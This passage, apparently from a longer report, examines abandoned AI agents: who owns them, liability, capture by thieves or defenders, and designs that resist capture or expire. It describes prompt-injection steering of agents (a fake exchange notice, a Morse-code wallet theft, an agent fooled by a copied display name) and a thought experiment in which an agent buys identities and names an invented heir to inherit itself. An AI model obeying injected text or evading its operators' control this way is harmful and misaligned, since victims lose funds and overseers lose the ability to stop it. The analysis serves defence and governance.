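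*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a company called Parent builds a program, Orphan AI, to look for gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI then sets up its own company and sells medical software based on what it has found. Fagan argues that Parent should own the new company and everything it produces. The argument relies on accession, the doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Courts could also hold Parent strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

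Orphan AI is hardly ownerless in law, because people can trace it to Parent. Most abandoned agents are probably traceable too. For example, the price-watching agent's host has billing records that lead to the operator. Under Fagan's approach, the agent would still belong to the operator or the operator's heirs, and a captor would be stealing it.

Different rules would apply to an agent that nobody can trace. Hu and Fangting compare such agents to feral animals, which keep the abilities people bred into them but no longer have an owner to restrain them. They point out that feral animals do harm because they are good at surviving, not because anything has gone wrong with them. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. Under traditional property law, an unowned wild animal belongs to whoever captures it. Hu and Fangting expect the same rule to produce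 bounty markets for ownerless agents.

Fagan proposes a similar rule for untraceable AI. Software in a public cloud should go to whoever first gains decrypted access to it. That would require something close to full takeover, so emptying an agent's wallet or emailing it an instruction wouldn't make anyone its owner. But software on a private server that only one person or company uses should go to that user, much as courts have given wild bees to the owner of the land.

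This rule is meant to quickly find someone who will look after the agent, pay its taxes and take liability for the harm it causes. It may work for honest captors. But a thief has no reason to claim ownership and the liability that comes with it, so the rule would help least with the captors who do the most damage.

People who abandon a domestic animal can still be liable for harm it causes, although Hu and Fangting write that harms by feral animals "are nobody's". In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* makes an animal's "keeper", meaning anyone who owns or possesses it, liable for certain kinds of damage. Somebody who loses or gives up an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one.

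The Act doesn't cover software, but a similar rule would suit abandoned agents fairly well. If the price-watching agent did damage on day 10, its operator would be responsible. A thief who took full control on day 20 would be responsible for any damage from then on. If the thief lost interest on day 40 and left the agent running, the thief would remain responsible until someone else took it over. It is less clear who would be responsible if the thief had only steered the agent by email, because that may not count as possession.

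Such a rule would leave gaps. Under the *Animals Act 1971*, the keeper of an animal from a non-dangerous species is liable only if, among other conditions, the keeper knew about the unusual characteristic that led to the damage. An operator who didn't know the agent might commit fraud could escape liability in the same way. The rule would also do little for victims if the last keeper were dead, anonymous or broke.

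Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze or seize the agent's own funds, while still holding people responsible if they helped deploy the agent or profited from it. They also discuss giving agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them or make them carry insurance. They worry that full legal personhood would let people blame their agents for harm they had planned themselves. If a thief captures an agent, the thief may also empty its wallet before any victim reaches court, but insurance or a bond held by someone else would survive the theft.

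### Capture by defenders

A defender who takes over a rogue agent to stop it can end the danger without misusing the agent. The simplest way is to ask the company that runs the server or the model to switch the agent off. Fagan notes that the owner of a private server can cut the power or remove the drives even if the software is encrypted. Fagan also proposes giving cloud companies control over harmful agents that they can easily isolate.

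An outsider who breaks in is in a much weaker legal position. As Fagan points out, cloud contracts forbid it, and a US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, makes some kinds of unauthorised computer access a crime. An abandoned agent has no operator left to give permission, so a defender might be committing the same offence as a thief. Sekoia left the PlugX clean-up to national authorities for a similar reason. The law is probably less clear about a defender who emails an agent an instruction to shut itself down, since this doesn't involve a stolen password.

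Fagan suggests changing these rules to allow the capture of untraceable AI, and having governments or charities offer bounties when capture would cost more than the agent is worth. The first person to capture or eliminate a harmful agent would get the money. Government teams could compete too, but the government wouldn't own such agents by default, because that would discourage others from looking for them.

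The bounties might not need to be large. The price-watching agent with an empty wallet was worth about $46 to a thief, while each successful attack by mass email cost about $345. A bounty of just over $300 would make up the difference, if the emails were enough to shut the agent down. But bounties could also tempt people to release agents and collect the reward for catching them. Bounty hunters would also develop tools that work equally well on agents still in use, and an outsider often can't tell whether an agent's operator has gone.

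English law has a more cautious procedure for stray horses. Under the *Animals Act 1971*, someone who finds a horse that is on their land without permission can detain it, but must tell the police, and the owner if known, within 24 hours. If nobody claims the horse and pays for any damage within 96 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays, it becomes the property of the person holding it, who may sell it or have it destroyed. Until then, that person must take reasonable care of it. Under the Act, holding an animal to prevent damage doesn't by itself make someone its keeper, so they don't take on the previous keeper's liability.

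A cloud host could follow much the same steps with an agent that seems abandoned. It could suspend the agent, notify the operator and the police, wait a few days and then delete it. The wait would give an operator who was only on holiday a chance to object, although four days might be too short. The host would also have to keep a copy of the agent's files in the meantime, because deleting the price-watching agent's disk could destroy the only key to its $2,000.

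Sometimes there is no time to wait. The *Animals Act 1971* gives people a defence if they kill a dog that is attacking livestock and there is no other reasonable way to stop it. The defence also applies after the attack if the dog is still nearby, nobody is controlling it and there is no practicable way to find its owner. In either case they must tell the police within 48 hours. The defence covers only people who own the livestock or the land, or who act on the owner's authority. A similar rule for agents would let a company disable an abandoned agent that was attacking its systems, but a volunteer who came across the agent would still have to go to the host. Even the company would need to be careful, because the agent may share a server with other customers' work.

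## Which agent designs resist capture?

An operator has to protect an agent before disappearing, because nobody will be there afterwards to change its passwords or settings. Some designs make the agent harder to capture, while others shut it down when the operator stops responding, which leaves captors less to take. Most of these designs are either proposals or products made for agents still in use. The best historical case is a worm that its authors abandoned. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these designs protects an abandoned agent.

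### Sealing the keys

Keeping the price-watching agent's wallet key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would stop a thief from copying it off the server's disk. Hu and Fangting point out that if the agent creates the key inside the TEE, even the person who launched the agent can't take it out. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside. Anyone dealing with the agent can then check that the processor is genuine and that nobody has altered the program.

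Sealing the key in a TEE therefore makes it hard to empty the wallet or take over the agent, even for somebody who controls the server. But the TEE protects only what is inside it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that the protection has to cover the model, the agent's memory, its tools and its messages to other agents. The price-watching agent's model runs on somebody else's computers, so a TEE on the agent's own server would not protect the model.

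Researchers have also broken several TEEs. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. With the Intel keys, they could forge attestations that made an unprotected machine pass as a sealed one. This defeated the protection of every application built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network, whose team ran Spore.fun.

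The attack requires physical access to a machine, and Intel and AMD don't intend their TEEs to stop such attacks. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation, with software alone.

If the equipment were the thief's only cost, attacking an agent with $114,072, as the surviving Spore.fun agent had, would be profitable on average at any chance of success above about 0.9%. For the price-watching agent's $2,000, the chance would have to exceed 50%, although a thief could reuse the equipment on other agents. The thief also needs access to the right machine, which is difficult in a guarded data centre, but many blockchain networks let anyone join with their own machine, wherever it is.

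Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, doesn't expect a hardware fix soon, so he proposes checking who manages the machine. A company signs a certificate for the unique ID of each processor it looks after, and anyone who receives an attestation can check that it came from one of those processors. The check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. This defence relies on the company to guard its machines, and an agent that uses it has a known host that can stop it by switching the machine off.

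### Persuading an agent to use a sealed key

Suppose the price-watching agent's wallet key is sealed in a TEE. A thief emails the agent a notice that its exchange has moved and that it must transfer its balance to a new address. If the agent acts on the notice, it requests the payment and the program inside the TEE signs it. The thief gets the $2,000 even though the key never leaves the TEE. The attestation is still valid, because it confirms only that the right program is running and doesn't check whether the program's decisions are sensible.

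The theft from the Grok-linked wallet also relied on persuading the AI. The OECD attributes it to how the AI interpreted a Morse code message, not to a flaw in the blockchain software.

One remedy is to restrict the agent's use of its key with fixed rules. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system, the agent can request a payment, but a separate program checks the request against the owner's rules before signing. This check fails if the agent's software can access the signing functions directly. The owner can also freeze any agent at any time, but that protection ends when the owner dies.

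*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes putting the rules in the wallet, as a program on a blockchain. The owner signs a permission in advance that lists whom the agent may pay, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. The wallet refuses any other payment, even if a thief has the agent's key. Acharya argues for the design but does not test it, and acknowledges that an agent could still do undesirable things within its limits. If the price-watching agent may buy any token, for example, a thief can persuade it to buy a worthless one.

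Acharya also describes agents that run in several TEEs, all of which must sign each payment. That helps if a thief breaks into one TEE. It would probably help much less against steering, because an email that steers one copy of a model may also steer the other copies that read it.

A spending cap normally gives the operator time to notice a theft, but it can make the theft unprofitable even when nobody is watching. If the price-watching agent could send at most $10 a day to new addresses, a thief could take no more than $310 in the 31 days before the agent's model credit runs out. That is less than the estimated $345 cost of each successful attempt by mass email. With a cap of $50 a day, the thief could take up to $1,550.

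Operators can also limit whose text the agent acts on. TodayOnChain reports that after the Grok theft, Bankr stopped acting on replies posted on X and introduced optional lists of approved internet addresses and keys with restricted permissions. Limits that the service imposes can protect an abandoned account, but nobody will be there to turn on optional ones.

A list of trusted senders protects an agent only if the agent can reliably recognise them. Ash, one of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, accepted a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Trusted addresses can also get new owners. If a well-funded agent obeyed only emails from an address at its own domain, whoever bought that domain after it lapsed could send the agent orders.

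### Signed commands and the Conficker worm

Digital signatures can keep outsiders from giving commands, as they did with Conficker, a worm that spread to millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Every day, each infected machine generated the same list of 250 domain names from the date and contacted them for new software. Its creators had to register only one. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that many other groups worked out the method and registered some of the names. Anyone who controlled PlugX's old address could send commands to its infected machines, but these groups couldn't command Conficker because they couldn't produce its creators' signatures.

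Before releasing a file, Conficker's authors computed its hash, M, a number that changes if anyone alters the file. They encrypted the file with M as the password, and signed M using a private number, d, that only they knew:

Sig = M^d mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Every copy of the worm contained N and a matching public number, e, which it used to recover the hash:

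M = Sig^e mod N

The worm decrypted the file with M, computed the hash of the result and ran the file only if the two hashes matched. Outsiders could read N and e in any copy of the worm, but they couldn't sign their own files without d. According to Symantec's *The Downadup Codex* (Downadup is another name for Conficker), the worm also patched the Windows flaw it had come in through, so that other attackers couldn't use it.

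In early 2009, Microsoft, domain registries and security companies began registering or blocking the names on the list every day. This cut most infected machines off from the worm's authors. Two mistakes in March let the authors update some machines to a version that used 50,000 names a day and could pass files from one infected machine to another. SRI International noted that defenders had no comparable way to block those transfers. Even so, the authors seem to have given up soon afterwards. In April 2010 a Symantec executive told Dark Reading (2010) that they had effectively abandoned the worm in May 2009, with 6.5 million machines still infected.

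That left a worm that nobody was commanding. Defenders could count the daily requests they received from infected machines, but without the worm creators' key they couldn't reply with a command to delete it, as Sekoia could have done with PlugX. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, and no visible effect from national clean-up campaigns. It suggests that some internet providers may have thought the neutralised worm wasn't worth the effort.

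The signature protected the worm, but not the computers it was on. The Register (2015) reports that 12 million internet addresses contacted the defenders' servers over six weeks, and that about 284,000 of those addresses also had infections of GameOver Zeus, another type of malware. Some of this overlap may come from different computers sharing an address. But a thief who can't command an abandoned agent could still break into its server and use the server for something else.

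An agent could apply the same check to its standing instructions and load only files that its operator had signed. That would have stopped the researcher who got Ash to replace its instruction files. It wouldn't stop someone from persuading the agent by email to make a payment. Conficker could ignore any file without a valid signature, but an agent has to read prices, emails and web pages that its operator never signed. Someone who controlled the server could also remove the check from the agent's software, unless that software ran inside a TEE.

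*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a similar check for agents. Before the agent acts, the person authorising it signs a statement of what it may do, during what period and under which instructions, and the statement goes into a log that only accepts additions. The protocol is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. Its time limit is an important addition because Conficker's signature check had no end date.

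### Approval by several people

A single key can be stolen or lost. Algithami describes wallets that divide the power to sign among several parties, so that stealing one key isn't enough to sign.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key within five years. Suppose also that each keyholder has a 10% chance each year of dying, losing the key or losing interest, so that 59% of them remain after five years. If all of these events are independent, the number of signatures required has a large effect:

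| Signatures needed | Thieves get enough keys within five years | Owners can still act after five years |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 59% |
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 93% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 63% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 21% |

Requiring two signatures out of three makes both theft and lockout less likely than relying on a single key. Requiring all three makes theft very unlikely, but the owners will probably lock themselves out. Assuming that each key is lost or stolen independently makes the shared designs look safer than they are, because three colleagues may all leave when their company closes.

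Resistance to capture also depends on which actions need the keyholders' approval. If every payment needs it, nobody can steer the agent into sending money away, but the agent can't pay its own bills after the keyholders leave. If only changes to its rules need approval, the agent can keep running, but outsiders can still steer it within those rules.

### Names that last and models that run locally

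Drop-catchers can't take a name that never lapses. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents create their own identifiers from cryptographic keys, without a registrar or a renewal date. An operator can get some of the same protection by registering an ordinary domain for up to ten years. But if an agent with a permanent name has stopped and nobody has its wallet key, customers who still use the name may be sending money that no one can ever spend.

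A permanent name also gives a thief more reason to steal the key behind it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent whose identity and funds both depend on one secret key, so anyone who copies the key gets both. Replacing it with a new key calculated from the old one doesn't help, because the thief can do the same calculation. The agent's host can also still halt it.

If an agent runs an open-weight model locally, no provider can retire the model or close the agent's account. There is also no model account for a thief to drain, although the agent's processors may be worth stealing. But this design does not prevent steering, and may make it easier. In PromptArmor's tests, attacks succeeded five times as often against the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro as against Claude Fable 5.2, which is available only as a hosted service. If someone does capture the agent, no provider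 can cut off their access to the model.

### Ending the agent when its operator stops responding

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* points out that an agent may keep working after losing its authority mid-task, whereas a person stops. Several designs address this by ending an agent's access unless somebody renews it.

The simplest design gives the agent short-lived credentials. In Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, an agent receives a new credential for each task, which expires when the task ends or sooner. This suits jobs with a clear end, but the price-watching agent's job has none. Something would have to keep issuing it credentials, and an automatic system might do so for years after the operator had gone. An opinion article in Cyber Daily proposes an "authority lease", which expires unless a named human owner confirms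 that the agent should continue.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials for agents that launch other agents. Services often have to ask a central server whether a credential is still valid, and Deochake warns that this can leave "zombie agents" working for minutes to hours after their operator shuts them down. The proposed credentials work only while the agent's parent keeps sending signs of life, which a service can check without asking a central server. But if the parent is itself an abandoned agent and keeps sending signs of life, everything below it keeps running. The signs of life at the top of the chain therefore have to come from a person.

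Companies can already buy some of these controls. Microsoft offers time-limited access for agents, and its policies can require somebody to reconfirm an agent periodically. Services would probably need a single standard for agent identity to all recognise the same expiry, but as of mid-2026 no standards body had ratified one (Forkast, 2026).

None of these sources measures how often expiry prevents capture, but the invented rates from the earlier comparison give a rough idea of how much it could help. The exposed agent is easy to reach, while the self-funding agent is hard to capture and pays its own bills. Suppose each agent loses all its access and funds a fixed time after its operator's last sign of life, and the operator disappears right after that sign.

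| Time limit | Exposed agent: captured first | Exposed agent: independent first | Self-funding agent: independent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 6% | 80% |
| 30 days | 53% | 4% | 8% |
| 7 days | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 day | 3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A 30-day limit has fairly little effect on the exposed agent, because outsiders usually capture it within that time. It affects the self-funding agent much more, cutting its chance of becoming independent from 80% to 8%. Expiry therefore works best on the agents least likely to be captured or shut down over unpaid bills.

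A time limit on an agent's access has to cover everything the agent can use. A cloud credential may expire on schedule while a wallet key keeps working, so the wallet needs its own rule, such as returning the money to the operator or an heir. The agent also mustn't be able to renew its own access. If the key that signs the operator's check-ins is stored on the agent's server, the agent or a thief could fake them to extend that access.

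A short limit can also shut down an agent whose operator is in hospital or on a long holiday. Losing a price-watching agent for a week does little harm, but an agent that manages a hospital's medicine stocks would need a backup.

### Passing the agent to an heir

An agent's operator could arrange for someone else to take it over instead of letting it end. Companies already do this by transferring a departing employee's agents to the employee's manager, and Microsoft now provides templates that also notify co-sponsors. This works reasonably well because a company knows who its employees are and when they leave, but a manager who inherits forty agents may not look at any of them.

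Hu and Fangting explore what succession would require where there is no employer. Their fictional Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then play both designer and attacker, with help from language models, to see how it would fail:

1. An agent earns its own keep and sends its owner the profit. Owning it means having a private key, and nothing more.
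2. The owner dies, and the agent keeps trading.
3. The designers introduce the standard. A registry records the death and the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a common pool.
4. Attackers forge a death certificate or bribe witnesses, and the standard hands them a living person's agent. Others hide a real death so that they can keep collecting the agent's income. Somebody who stands to inherit a valuable agent also has a reason to kill its owner.
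5. The designers require several witnesses who lose money if they lie, a waiting period in which the owner can prove they are alive, and stricter checks that owners and heirs are human. These changes work, but they make a verified human identity more valuable to fake.
6. An agent buys identity documents, hires people to pass the biometric checks for it, and names as its heir an invented human whose wallet it controls. When its real owner dies, it inherits itself.

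This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how likely any of these attacks is, but it does show that succession can create a new way to capture an agent. A thief originally had to steal the owner's key, but under the standard a false report of the owner's death could be enough. Hu and Fangting also acknowledge that nothing forces anyone to follow such a standard, and an agent designed to outlive its owner could ignore it.

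Parts of the idea already exist in ERC-7878, an Ethereum standard that lets people write a will for their tokens and name executors, who can transfer the tokens after an announcement and a waiting period. The standard was written for passive property, whereas an agent can keep spending the estate during the waiting period.

Expiry avoids the hardest part of this problem, which is proving that the operator has died. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* observes that people can prove they are alive but can't testify to their own death, so a succession scheme has to rely on witnesses. Under an expiry scheme, the agent stops unless its operator gives a sign of life. Faking that sign would take the operator's own key, not just a convincing human identity.

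### Keeping thieves out without locking owners out

The table compares the designs against the three forms of capture. The last column shows whether someone with a legitimate reason, such as an heir, a host or a court, could still stop the agent after its operator has gone.

| Design | Stripping | Steering | Full takeover | Legitimate shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sealed in a TEE | Strong protection for the wallet, unless the thief can attack the processor | None | Strong protection, with the same exception | The host can do it, but the money may be lost |
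| Signed commands | None | Protects standing instructions only | Some protection | The host can do it; an heir needs the operator's key |
| Approval by several people | Strong protection if payments need approval | Strong protection if payments need approval | Some protection | Possible while enough keyholders remain |
| Name that never lapses | Protects the name only | Stops orders from a lapsed address | None | No effect |
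| Local model | No model account to drain, but processors to steal | None; often weaker than a hosted model | None | Only whoever controls the machine |
| Limits on whose text counts | None | Strong protection, unless the thief can pose as a trusted source | None | The host can do it; a stranger's message can't |
| Spending cap in the wallet | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | No effect |
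| Expiry or required sign of life | Strong protection after the deadline | Strong protection after the deadline | Strong protection after the deadline | Automatic |

Sealed keys, signed commands and shared approval all keep thieves out by requiring something a thief doesn't have. After the operator disappears, heirs and defenders may not have it either. Conficker's signature check, for example, prevented defenders from removing it by sending it a command, which is how they removed PlugX from thousands of computers.

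Sealing an agent against thieves without giving it an end date is therefore risky, because an agent that nobody can capture has longer to become independent. Several modest protections would work better for the price-watching agent. Its wallet could be restricted to trading well-known tokens and sending money to its exchange and its operator, and could be set to return the balance if the operator did not check in for 30 days. Its model and server credentials could expire on the same day. A thief could still persuade the agent to make some bad trades during those 30 days, but would find it hard to take the $2,000.

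Operators who want an agent to outlive them won't set an end date for it, and careless ones may not think to. Cloud hosts and model providers could require every customer who runs an agent to check in regularly, which would cover the careless operators and many of the determined ones. This requirement would miss agents that run local models on their operators' own computers or on anonymous blockchain networks. If such an agent also keeps its keys sealed, it is among the hardest to capture or switch off.
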